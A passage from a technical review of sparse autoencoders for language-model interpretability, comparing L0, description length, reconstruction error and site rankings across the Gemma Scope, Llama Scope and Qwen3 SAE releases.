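$$\log_2 \binom{M}{k} + kB.$$

The table assumes 7 bits per coefficient and 50 active latents.

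| Bits per token | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active | 486 | 786 |
| Their coefficients | 350 | 350 |
| Total | 836 | 1,136 |

Both SAEs have an L0 of 50, but the wider one sends 36% more information. To stay within 836 bits, it could use only about 36 latents per token.

The extra bits buy a better reconstruction. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised squared error of their GPT-4 SAEs, with $n$ latents and $k$ active:

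$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

At $k = 50$, this gives about 0.48 for the narrower dictionary and 0.33 for the wider one. Two sites with equal L0 but different widths could therefore show a large gap even if their activations were equally easy to reconstruct.

### Choosing SAEs by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet a fixed error tolerance. They train SAEs with different widths and sparsities, round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and compute the average number of bits from how often each latent takes each value. For quick estimates they use an upper bound, $L_0(B + \log_2 M)$, which is higher than the formula above because it also counts the bits needed to specify the order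 in which the latents are listed.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the bound gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens is the opposite extreme, since it needs only one active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, apparently by multiplying two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives 2,006 bits, so the SAE still has the shortest description. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, since the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing.

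The dictionary of whole texts would score best on L0 alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they compared SAEs that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same test error. The latents looked like whole digits in very sparse, wide SAEs and like small fragments in dense, narrow ones. The SAE with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes, which can be reused in several digits. This result is encouraging, but the data are far simpler than a language model's activations, and the latents were judged by eye.

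Minimising description length can also reduce unnecessary feature splitting in an SAE. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. Two latents, one for each feature, give an L0 of 0.20. Three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", give 0.19, so minimising L0 would split the features. Coding each latent's on/off state separately takes 0.938 bits for two latents and 0.954 for three, so minimising description length would leave the features whole. If A and B occurred together on 8% of tokens, three latents would take only 0.685 bits, and splitting would give the shorter description.

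The method requires many training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) object in *Sparse but Wrong* that it cannot select an L0 at a given width, because SAEs with the same width but different L0 do not reconstruct equally well. Using the method across sites also requires a tolerance that means the same thing at each site. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow a tolerance on the model's loss, which has the same unit at every site, but a loss tolerance can be too easy to meet. At the attention output of layer 13 in Gemma-7B, replacing the output with zeros raises the loss by only 0.014, so with a tolerance of 0.02 the shortest description there would be zero bits.

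### Layers that need different numbers of latents

An L0 of 50 may be generous at one layer and meagre at another. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, derive a simple rule for an idealised case in which concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1 and each latent stands for one concept. If the dictionary includes a concept, the concept's frequency counts towards L0. If the dictionary leaves it out, the same frequency counts towards the squared error. So

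$$\text{squared error} + L_0 = \text{average number of concepts present}.$$

If one site has 30 concepts per token and another has 60, the best SAEs with an L0 of 20 miss 10 and 40 concepts per token, or 33% and 67% of the squared length. The difference comes from the number of concepts at each site, not from poor training.

Several measurements suggest that the number of concepts a language model represents varies with depth, although nobody can count the true concepts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates an effective number of features by applying the entropy formula for effective rank to each latent's share of the total activation. In Pythia-70M, the estimate peaks in the early MLPs and then declines. It covers a whole sample of text, whereas L0 is measured per token, so a layer could have many features and still use only a few at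 a time. The estimate also comes from SAEs, so it depends partly on how well they were trained at each layer.

*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) avoids that dependence by compressing GPT-2's activations without an SAE. At the third block, 150 bits per token were enough to match the predictions from uncompressed activations. Encoding eight active latents from a dictionary of 16,384 would take roughly the same number of bits. Deeper blocks required more bits for the same prediction quality.

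Zhuo and colleagues provide the most detailed layer-by-layer evidence, although their tool predicts MLP outputs and lets a latent contribute to later layers as well as its own. With exactly 10 latents at every layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. When the tool could divide the same total freely among layers, it used 12 to 14 latents in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer. Some of this shift happens because late layers can reuse earlier latents, so the allocation doesn't cleanly measure how many latents each layer needs. In McDougall and colleagues' multi-layer tools, allocations rose through the earlier layers, then also dropped near the end of the network.

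Freeing the allocation lowered FVU in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and some layers were still harder to reconstruct than others. Across the whole model, doubling the number of active latents lowered FVU by about 9%. If that trend continued, halving FVU would take about 200 times as many active latents. It is therefore unrealistic to correct for differences in difficulty by raising L0 until every layer has the same error.

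### SAEs trained at the wrong L0

L0 also affects what the latents represent. If an SAE can activate fewer latents on a token than there are features present, it can reduce its error by combining features that often occur together into one latent. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature B on another 40%, each with a size of 1. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per token. With one latent for A and one for B, it misses a feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. With one latent for A and one for "A and B", it makes no error, but neither latent represents B alone.

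Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for a simplified SAE. When L0 is too low, small changes that mix features reduce the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. They tested this on synthetic activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, yet the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to 5 latents. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct.

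Mixing also occurs between features that rarely occur together, in which case the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. Raising L0 later in training did not fully repair an SAE whose L0 had started too low, but lowering it from too high a value worked.

To find the right L0 in a real model, where nobody knows the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the dictionary directions $d_i$ overlap:

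$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs } i \neq j.$$

If many latents contain part of the same common feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. On the synthetic data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. The SAEs detected known concepts best near the L0 below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises steeply. That L0 was around 200 at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and at layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B.

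Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so many of them may contain mixed latents. The evidence that the right L0 changes with depth is much weaker. The few layers tested gave similar values, but some of the curves are flat enough near the minimum to hide a considerable difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding an exact optimum.

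The right L0 also depends on width. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the right L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present on average. So if two SAEs have the same L0 but different widths, that L0 can be too high for one and too low for the other. Using a single L0 at every layer carries the same risk if layers differ in how many features they contain.

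### Reading curves of fidelity against sparsity

Researchers plot quality against L0 as a curve because a single point doesn't show whether an SAE is better or just uses more latents. McDougall and colleagues, for example, fix the width, train SAEs with several L0 targets, and plot FVU or delta loss at each. This normally takes a separate training run per point, so some of the variation along a curve comes from retraining. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) instead trains one SAE to work at every L0 up to 128. That SAE matched or beat SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128, and every point on its curve uses the same dictionary.

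Curves from two sites can be ranked only if they use the same fidelity formula and baseline, cover the same range of L0, come from SAEs of equal width, and do not cross. If FVU falls from 0.30 to 0.20 at one site as L0 rises from 20 to 100, and from 0.35 to 0.15 at another, the first site is easier to reconstruct with few latents and the second with many, so neither is easier overall. If the widths differ, it helps to replot the curves against bits per token. This moves the wider SAE's curve to the right, so the curves may then cross.

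Even a clear ranking of sites applies only to the fidelity score plotted on the vertical axis. In both Gemma Scope releases, sites with similar FVU differ clearly in delta loss.

A lower curve doesn't necessarily mean better latents either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic test with 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34. The SAEs whose latents best matched its features had poor explained variance. These were Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation using only the first part of their dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring purer latents can never improve the best achievable curve, which follows almost directly from the definitions because adding a requirement cannot make more solutions available. Their toy model is more useful for comparing sites, because it shows that the benefit of mixing concepts in a latent depends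 on how often the concepts occur together. If concepts occur together more often at one site, its SAEs may get a better curve by mixing more of them.

### Dead and very frequent latents

Two SAEs with the same width and L0 can use very different fractions of their dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without measures to prevent them, and 7% in their largest SAE with such measures. With more live latents, the same L0 can convey more information. Wang and colleagues' layer 7 attention SAE has 3,200 live latents, so the choice of which 32 are active can convey at most 255 bits. Their layer 23 residual-stream SAE has 32,700 live latents, which raises the limit to 362 bits.

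Very frequent latents have a similar effect. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, and 20 of the latents each fire on half of all tokens. Those 20 contribute 10 of the 50. If the other latents all fire equally often, coding which latents are active takes about 425 bits per token, compared with 490 if all 16,384 fired equally often. Readers also learn little about a particular piece of text from a latent that is active half the time.

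*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tested whether training creates the latents that fire frequently. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the directions of all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens were removed, and a new SAE trained on what remained had hardly any frequent latents. Removing the same number of less frequent latents did not have this effect, so the frequent ones seem to reflect something in the activations. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, which lets an SAE represent positive and negative values along one line. Some track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, mostly before layer 10. The number of frequent latents rises sharply just before the model's output, so the same L0 may leave less room for rare, specific latents there.

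In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalise frequent latents directly. The main penalty pushes L0 towards a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2.$$

A second penalty applies to latents that fire too often, and an aggressive version eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time. With that limit, an L0 of 50 requires at least 500 latents. Rarer latents turned out to be slightly easier to explain, which supports the penalty. But if Sun, Stolfo and colleagues are right that some signals are genuinely frequent, the SAE has to split those signals among rarer latents or leave them in its error. The penalty would probably do the most harm at layers with many such signals. Two SAEs with the same L0, one from each Gemma Scope release, are therefore not the same kind of dictionary.

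### The case for plain L0

L0 has advantages over the alternatives. It needs no choice of coefficient precision or error tolerance, and anyone can recompute it from the latents. Gao and colleagues list direct control of L0 as a benefit of TopK because it simplifies comparisons between SAEs. For two SAEs of equal width at one site, fixing L0 is a sound way to compare their errors, provided the comparison covers several L0 values and also checks the latents themselves. L0 also has the same practical meaning at different sites. If it is 50 at two sites, someone who wants to inspect every active latent on a token has about 50 to read at either one.

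L0 is almost always computed with the same formula, and its noise is small. McDougall and colleagues average over about two million tokens, so even if the count varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error would be about 0.02 for independent tokens. An L0 of zero has a clear meaning, but the unit is less clear because activating one more latent conveys more information in a wider dictionary. L0 also cannot guarantee similar difficulty across sites, which a fair comparison requires. Fixing L0 at 50 everywhere controls how many latents an SAE uses, but 50 may be more than enough at one layer and too few to keep features separate at another.

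## Three public releases that rank the sites differently

Three teams have trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer in a model, and their results differ on which site's SAEs do best. In Google's Gemma models, Lieberum and colleagues, and later McDougall and colleagues from the same group, found that residual-stream SAEs raise the model's loss more than SAEs at the other two sites, although FVU is about equal at all three. In Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs were generally best on L0, explained variance and delta loss. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, an unrelated team, also He and colleagues, found that SAEs on the residual stream and MLP output preserve the model's performance better than SAEs on the attention output.

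At face value, residual-stream SAEs do the most harm in Gemma and the least in Llama. Much of this conflict is probably not real. The few exact figures for Llama 3.1 8B rank the sites in the same order as Gemma's, and the Qwen3 order may come from a loss score that depends on ablation. The disagreement about reconstruction is smaller but harder to resolve.

### What each team published

The Gemma Scope paper has the best-documented ranking. Lieberum and colleagues plot delta loss against L0 for all three sites at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then do the same for more layers spread evenly through both models. They describe the results as consistent and say they vary smoothly with depth.

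McDougall and colleagues state the same ranking for Gemma Scope 2 but do not plot it. The figure they cite covers only residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 3 1B. The same group used nearly the same methods both times, so the second statement adds little independent evidence.

The Llama Scope paper shows results for all 256 of its SAEs in one plot and summarises the site ranking in a sentence that uses three scores. One of them, L0, gives almost no information about how the sites differ, because the team trained every SAE to use 50 latents per token and then set a threshold that keeps the average at 50.

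The Qwen3-Instruct SAE paper reports scores by layer and site for the 1.7B and 4B models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of Qwen SAEs that covers seven models but only the residual stream, so it cannot be used to rank the sites.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2, mostly base | Gemma 3, base and chat | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, chat |
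| Attention output | before $W_O$ | before $W_O$ | after $W_O$ | after $W_O$ |
| MLP output | after a final normalisation | after a final normalisation | no final normalisation | no final normalisation |
| Explained variance | subtracts the mean | subtracts the mean | does not subtract it | subtracts the mean |
| Loss score | rise in loss | rise in loss | rise in loss | "recovery", no formula |
| L0 | a range at each place | 10 and 100 | 50 | 80 and 160 (1.7B), 80 (4B) |
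| Width at all sites | 16K and 65K (2B), 16K and 131K (9B) | 16K and 256K | 32K and 128K | 16K and 65K (1.7B), 16K (4B) |
| SAE type | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
| Test text | Gemma 1 pretraining mix | Gemma 3 pretraining mix | SlimPajama, a public pretraining mix | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |

### An ambiguous loss score in the Qwen3 paper

The Qwen3 team calls its main score "Delta LM loss", which normally means the rise in loss, so lower is better. But the paper gives no formula and describes the score as the extent to which the model's original performance "can be recovered" after the replacement. That sounds like loss recovered, where higher is better.

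The two readings can produce opposite rankings of the same SAEs. At layer 12 of Pythia-2.8B, the residual-stream SAE had by far the highest percentage of loss recovered, as in the Qwen3 ranking, but also by far the highest delta loss, as in the Gemma ranking. If the Qwen3 score is loss recovered, the Qwen3 and Gemma results may not conflict.

Rescaling doesn't always have this effect, since the percentages at layer 20 of the same model were nearly equal. So even if the Qwen3 score is loss recovered, readers can't work out the delta losses from it. The Qwen3 team could settle this by publishing the original, spliced and ablated losses for each layer and site.

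### Exact figures for Llama 3.1 8B

The Llama Scope paper gives an exact delta loss for one residual-stream SAE at layer 15, which has about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 50 and raises the base model's loss by 0.162. Wang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and the same L0 on the attention output of the same layer. It raised the loss by 0.0084, even though half its latents were dead. The residual-stream SAE raised the loss about 19 times as much, despite having four times as many latents.

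The later paper's five authors all worked on Llama Scope too, and they used the same framework and training text. But the two figures come from separate runs, and a result from one layer cannot refute a statement about what is "generally" true of 32 layers. Even so, a factor of 19 is far too large for small differences in testing to explain, and the difference also agrees with the results from Gemma and Pythia.

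The explained variance part of the Llama Scope ranking may well be correct, but the formula behind it favours sites where the mean activation vector is long. Anyone could check this part without training a new SAE, by computing the mean activation at each site and converting the scores.

### Which differences could explain the rankings

The Gemma Scope and Qwen3 teams used the same type of SAE and the same explained variance formula, and both used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so none of these can be the main cause of their disagreement. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both have base-model results, so chat training cannot explain why their rankings differ.

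The length of the test text is unlikely to explain why the three releases rank the sites differently. The Gemma and Qwen3 teams both tested on 1,024 tokens, and the Llama Scope team cut its documents to the same length. A difference in length could have mattered, because Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error varies with token position differently at each site in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. The error for the attention output rose quickly and was almost flat after 100 tokens. The error for the MLP output peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. The error for the residual stream kept rising for longer, so very short texts would make residual-stream SAEs look better.

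Numerical precision is even less likely to explain the different rankings. Llama Scope used a 16-bit number format throughout, and Lieberum and colleagues found that switching from 32 bits to that format made a negligible difference.

Nobody has isolated the effect of reading the attention output before $W_O$ rather than after it. The two releases that read it before $W_O$ are also the two for Gemma, which normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The published results therefore cannot separate the effects of reading point, normalisation and model family.

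The normalisation could give Gemma's attention SAEs an advantage. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the attention heads' combined result in the right direction but 10% too short. In Gemma, the output is still 10% too short after $W_O$, but the normalisation then restores its length. In Llama or Qwen3, the shortened output is added directly to the residual stream. Gemma Scope reconstructions tend to be about 10% too short, so this correction may matter, though it cannot fix errors in direction.

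The Llama Scope team used no auxiliary loss to revive dead latents and wrote that they were rarely a problem. Wang and colleagues later found many of them in the same SAEs, mainly at the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. Dead latents put attention SAEs at a disadvantage, and they are the only candidate cause whose effect anyone has come close to isolating. Wang and colleagues' initialisation method revived nearly all the dead latents at layer 15 but lowered delta loss by only about 7%. An effect of that size could change a close ranking, but not one with a 19-fold gap. The effect may be larger at layers with more dead latents, such as layer 7.

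**Training settings.** The Qwen3 team used one learning rate and one sparsity weight at every site, and its description of training includes no rescaling of activations. It also used the same *bandwidth* as Gemma Scope, 0.001. The bandwidth is the range around each JumpReLU threshold within which training can adjust that threshold. Lieberum and colleagues chose 0.001 for activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1, and found that larger values made reconstructions less accurate. If the Qwen3 team didn't rescale, the same bandwidth would be larger relative to the activations at sites where activations are shorter, which usually include the attention output. This would fit the Qwen3 ranking, but only retraining could show whether the bandwidth matters.

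**Sparsity.** Each team used the same L0 settings at all three sites, but equal L0 does not give every site the same number of useful latents. Lieberum and colleagues estimated how strongly each active latent affects the model's score for the correct next token. They turned these effects into proportions $p_i$ and computed

$$r = \frac{\exp\big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\big)}{\text{number of active latents}}.$$

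If 50 latents are active and the numerator is 20, $r$ is 0.4, so the effects are as concentrated as if 20 latents contributed equally and the rest did nothing. The total effect became more spread out as more latents were active, most strongly on the residual stream. Using a single L0 setting could therefore bias the comparison between sites. Gemma Scope avoids most of this problem because its ranking held over a range of L0 values, while Llama Scope has only one value.

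**Test text.** The choice of test text affects delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on parts of The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because their training text was mostly English. No team has tested its SAEs on another team's text, so it is unknown whether the text also changes the order of the sites. The Gemma and Llama SAEs are public, so running this test would take little effort.

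### One SAE on a base model and a chat model

The same SAE can score differently in different models. Llama Scope took the layer 15 SAE with a delta loss of 0.162 in the base model and spliced it into the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the loss rose by only 0.090 with the same L0. The geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 15% in the base model and 9% in the chat model.

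He and colleagues warn against concluding from this that an SAE trained on the base model works better on the chat model. They think the chat task is more robust to the SAE's errors. They tested the chat model on real conversations from the WildChat dataset, and presumably tested the base model on ordinary pretraining text. If so, both the model and the text changed, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

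Gemma Scope provides a partial check. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 9B's chat model and compared them with the base-model SAEs on the chat model's own responses. The base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat-model SAEs did. The gap was larger on FVU, perhaps because chat training adds features that take up variance but hardly affect the next token. Both sets of SAEs were tested on the same model and text, so this comparison is much better evidence that base-model SAEs transfer.

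Splicing in a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues point out that chat training teaches a model to write good responses, not to predict what users will type. The unmodified model may therefore predict prompts poorly enough that a reconstruction can improve its predictions by accident.

A similar problem could affect the Qwen3 results. The Qwen3 team measured loss in chat models on educational web pages, which chat training doesn't teach a model to predict either. A delta loss from that test isn't directly comparable with one from a base model on its own pretraining text. The mismatch between model and text might change the size of every score without reordering the sites, but no published result rules out reordering.

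Among the Llama Scope residual-stream SAEs, only those for the last layer had a delta loss or L0 that became significantly worse on the chat model. The activations there are one step from the model's output, so chat training may have changed them more, though the team did not investigate this.

### Testing each team's explanation on the other models

Each team explains its own ranking with a general property of transformers. A general property should also show up in the other teams' models.

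Lieberum and colleagues describe the residual stream as a bottleneck because an error there affects everything that follows, while even a large relative error in one sublayer's output is small compared with the whole stream. If this is right, residual-stream SAEs should have the highest delta loss in nearly any transformer, even when FVU is equal. The exact figures for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation, as do the earlier results from Pythia and Gemma-7B. The Qwen3 ranking fits only if the score is loss recovered.

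Llama Scope suggests that models spread features across layers, so an SAE trained on one sublayer's output receives only fragments of some features, which look like noise. The residual stream collects these fragments, so it should be easier to reconstruct. This explanation mainly concerns explained variance, and results from the other models support it only in part. In Gemma 2, FVU was about the same at all three sites, which counts against it. In Qwen3 4B, explained variance was notably low at the MLP outputs of the middle layers, as the explanation predicts, but high at both the attention outputs and the residual stream. The explanation seems to fit MLP outputs better than attention outputs.

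It also implies little about loss. Fragmented features could make a sublayer's output much harder to reconstruct without making its SAE raise the model's loss more, because the output usually has a much smaller norm than the residual stream.

The Qwen3 team proposes that the residual stream and MLP outputs encode meaning fairly directly, while attention outputs depend on interactions between tokens, so errors in attention outputs would do more damage. This is the least convincing of the three explanations. The residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier attention sublayers, so if information about context were especially hard to reconstruct, SAEs on the stream should reconstruct it poorly too.

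Results from other models are also evidence against it. Deleting the whole attention output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B hardly raised the loss. In GPT-2 small, SAE errors differed from random errors much more on the residual stream than on the attention output.

Wang and colleagues provide a more direct test in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 15, they kept only the highest-variance principal directions, adding more until the model recovered 99% of the loss from zero ablation. This took 39% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95% for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream. The attention output needed the fewest even though its target was probably the strictest in absolute terms, since 1% of the damage from deleting one attention output is usually a very small loss. At least in the middle of this model, the attention output seems the easiest site to replace without harming predictions.

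### Depth patterns in the Qwen models

The scores change smoothly with depth in Gemma 2 but less evenly in Qwen3. In the 28-layer Qwen3 1.7B model, SAEs on the residual stream and MLP output preserve most of the model's performance at layers 0 and 1. Their scores drop markedly at layers 2 to 4, then improve gradually through the last layer. The Qwen3 team suggests that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly, and takes the similarity between the two sites as evidence that the pattern reflects how the model computes.

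Massive activations are a rival explanation. Deng and colleagues removed activations with extremely large norms before training their SAEs, and found them most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially on the first token. If the first token's activation is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one, an error of 1% of its length is ten times as long as an ordinary activation. Such an error would barely lower explained variance, but it might affect later layers.

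A smaller Qwen3 model shows a sudden change at the same depth. For *qwen3-0.6b-SAE*, the individual developer juiceb0xc0de trained residual-stream SAEs on the 0.6B model with 32,768 latents and an L0 of about 50. Explained variance was 0.70 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 1, then jumped to 0.996 at layer 2 and stayed at 0.989 or above through layer 7. The unexplained share fell from 26% to 0.4% across one layer. A dominant direction that first appears at layer 2 would produce this jump, and it is a more plausible explanation than one layer making the model's content 65 times easier to reconstruct. juiceb0xc0de warns readers to check how the variance is distributed before comparing model families, and the same check is necessary before comparing layers 1 and 2 of this model.

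The evidence that massive activations cause the 1.7B dip is only suggestive. The 0.6B figures come from one training run per layer, and massive activations may start at a different depth in the larger model. Massive activations also usually stay about the same size until near the end of the model, which doesn't explain the gradual improvement from layer 5 onwards. Only one or two MLPs normally write them, but the dip in the MLP scores covers three layers. A simple test would be to leave the first token's activation unreplaced and see whether the dip disappears.

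The Qwen3 paper reports another odd result at layer 2, where the attention SAEs with 65,000 latents had unusually low explained variance at both L0 settings. The Qwen3 team suggests that attention patterns there are less stable, and that a larger dictionary splits features without improving the reconstruction. But a dictionary of 65,000 latents can include every latent of the 16,000-latent SAE, so with good training it should reconstruct at least as well. If the wider SAEs did worse than the narrow ones, the most likely cause is a training problem. Dead latents are an obvious candidate, since they became more common at attention outputs in Llama 3.1 8B as width increased.

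The low explained variance for middle-layer MLP outputs in Qwen3 4B has better support, because a different tool, trained to predict MLP outputs in Qwen3 8B, also had its largest errors in the middle layers. These outputs were therefore hard to reconstruct with two methods, in two models of the same family.

Depth patterns also depend on the task the latents are used for. Deng and colleagues built a toxicity detector for Qwen3 1.7B and 8B by choosing up to ten latents per layer that fired more often on toxic English text than on clean text. The detector flagged a new text if any chosen latent fired. In both models, the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.90, and the best layers formed a narrow band in the middle-to-late layers. A low score at an early layer could mean that the model has not yet represented toxicity there, so it isn't evidence of a poor SAE.

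### An experiment that would settle the disagreement

The easiest step is to score all the SAEs with one program, on the same texts. The Qwen3 team has promised to release its weights, and the others are already public. For every layer and site, the program should report FVU with the mean subtracted, KL divergence, and the model's loss with the original activations, the reconstruction, zeros and the average activation. It should do this with and without replacing the first token. If residual-stream SAEs have the highest delta loss in all three model families, the conflict over loss came from how the teams scored and summarised their results.

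Explaining any remaining differences would require training new SAEs with a single recipe. A reasonable design would use the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, and train SAEs on each model's attention output before $W_O$, attention output after $W_O$, MLP output and residual stream. With three layers, two L0 values and three random seeds, this would take 216 SAEs. Adding Gemma's attention output after its final normalisation would make 234, fewer than in the main Gemma Scope release. Each SAE could have only about 16,000 latents. The recipe should rescale the activations at each site and include a way to limit dead latents.

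Delta loss is directly comparable between the two attention SAEs in each model. A consistent gap between them in all three models would show that it matters whether an SAE reads before or after $W_O$. A gap only in Gemma would suggest that the normalisation is responsible, and the extra Gemma SAEs would test this. If the order of the three sites still changes between models under the same recipe, by more than the spread between seeds, then the models themselves differ and no single ranking applies to all of them.

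## Comparing scores between small and large models

Models of different sizes differ in several ways that affect an SAE's scores, even at the same site and relative depth. Delisle and Tan used one recipe on models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and the same settings gave different results on two of their Pythia models.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 32 |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 512 | 4,096 |
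| Latents, at four per dimension | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| 64 active latents as a share of dimensions | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Times the average latent fires during training | 2.6 million | 320,000 |

The SAE on the larger model has to describe eight times as many dimensions with the same number of active latents, and its average latent gets an eighth of the training examples. Raising the number of active latents in proportion to the dimensions would remove the first difference, but someone would then have to inspect 512 active latents per token instead of 64.

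The dominant direction also accounts for slightly more of the variance in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-160M. An SAE that reconstructed this direction perfectly and missed 20% of the remaining variance would have an FVU of 1.3% in the smaller model and 0.7% in the larger one. Finally, larger models start from a lower loss, so a given delta loss is a larger share of that loss.

### How reconstruction error scales

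Most work on this question starts from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. In one set of runs, they looked for the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute and found that it follows a power law. In the other, they trained each SAE until its error stopped improving. They call the compute-based approach arguably unprincipled for SAEs, because researchers want the latents, not the reconstructions. Training to convergence is also better for comparing models, because less of the difference in error then comes from the amount of training.

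Their fitted formula for GPT-4 has one term that shrinks as the dictionary widens and one that doesn't. With $n$ latents and $k$ active, the shrinking term is proportional to

$$n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)}.$$

The exponent is about 0.16 with 32 active latents and 0.22 with 128. Halving this part of the error takes about 70 times as many latents with 32 active, and 23 times as many with 128. The other term is a floor on the normalised error, about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. Gao and colleagues didn't expect a floor, because an infinitely wide dictionary can reconstruct anything. They suspect it exists because activations contain some components with little structure. On random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations.

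With the number of active latents held at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more total latents to reach the same error, and error fell with a smaller exponent as latents were added. The difference in exponents matters more the lower the target error. Suppose the exponent is 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one. Halving the error, ignoring any floor, then takes 32 times as many latents for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one, so no single ratio of widths would keep the two models' errors equal as the widths grow.

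*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) found a trend in the same direction in public models. With about 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion training tokens, explained variance near the middle of each model was 0.796 for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.743 for Qwen3 8B. Equal width gives the smaller model 16 latents per dimension and the larger one 8, so the larger model's lower score could reflect activations that are harder to reconstruct, a relatively narrower dictionary, or both. Each figure also comes from a single run. In Llama 3.1 8B, explained variance ranged from 0.681 to 0.713 across three layers, so the choice of layer alone could account for much of the 0.053 gap between the Qwen3 models.

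Even if reaching the same error takes ten times as many SAE latents on a large model as on a small one, the large model doesn't necessarily have ten times as many features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows why. In the paper's simplest model, every feature is a single direction, and the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best SAE with $N$ latents gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and its loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$, and so a slower fall in loss, would then mean a longer tail of rare features, which is plausible for a larger model that has learned more.

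But some features may take up several dimensions, like the points on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with four latents, or reconstruct it slightly better with 24. If the loss on such a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE spends $n$ latents on it, and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$ and

$$\text{features found} \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents learned about 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime. Their toy features that varied in length as well as direction stopped absorbing latents early, which is mildly reassuring. Until someone measures these exponents in real models,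 a worse scaling curve could mean more rare features, more latents spent on common ones, or both.

### Undertraining

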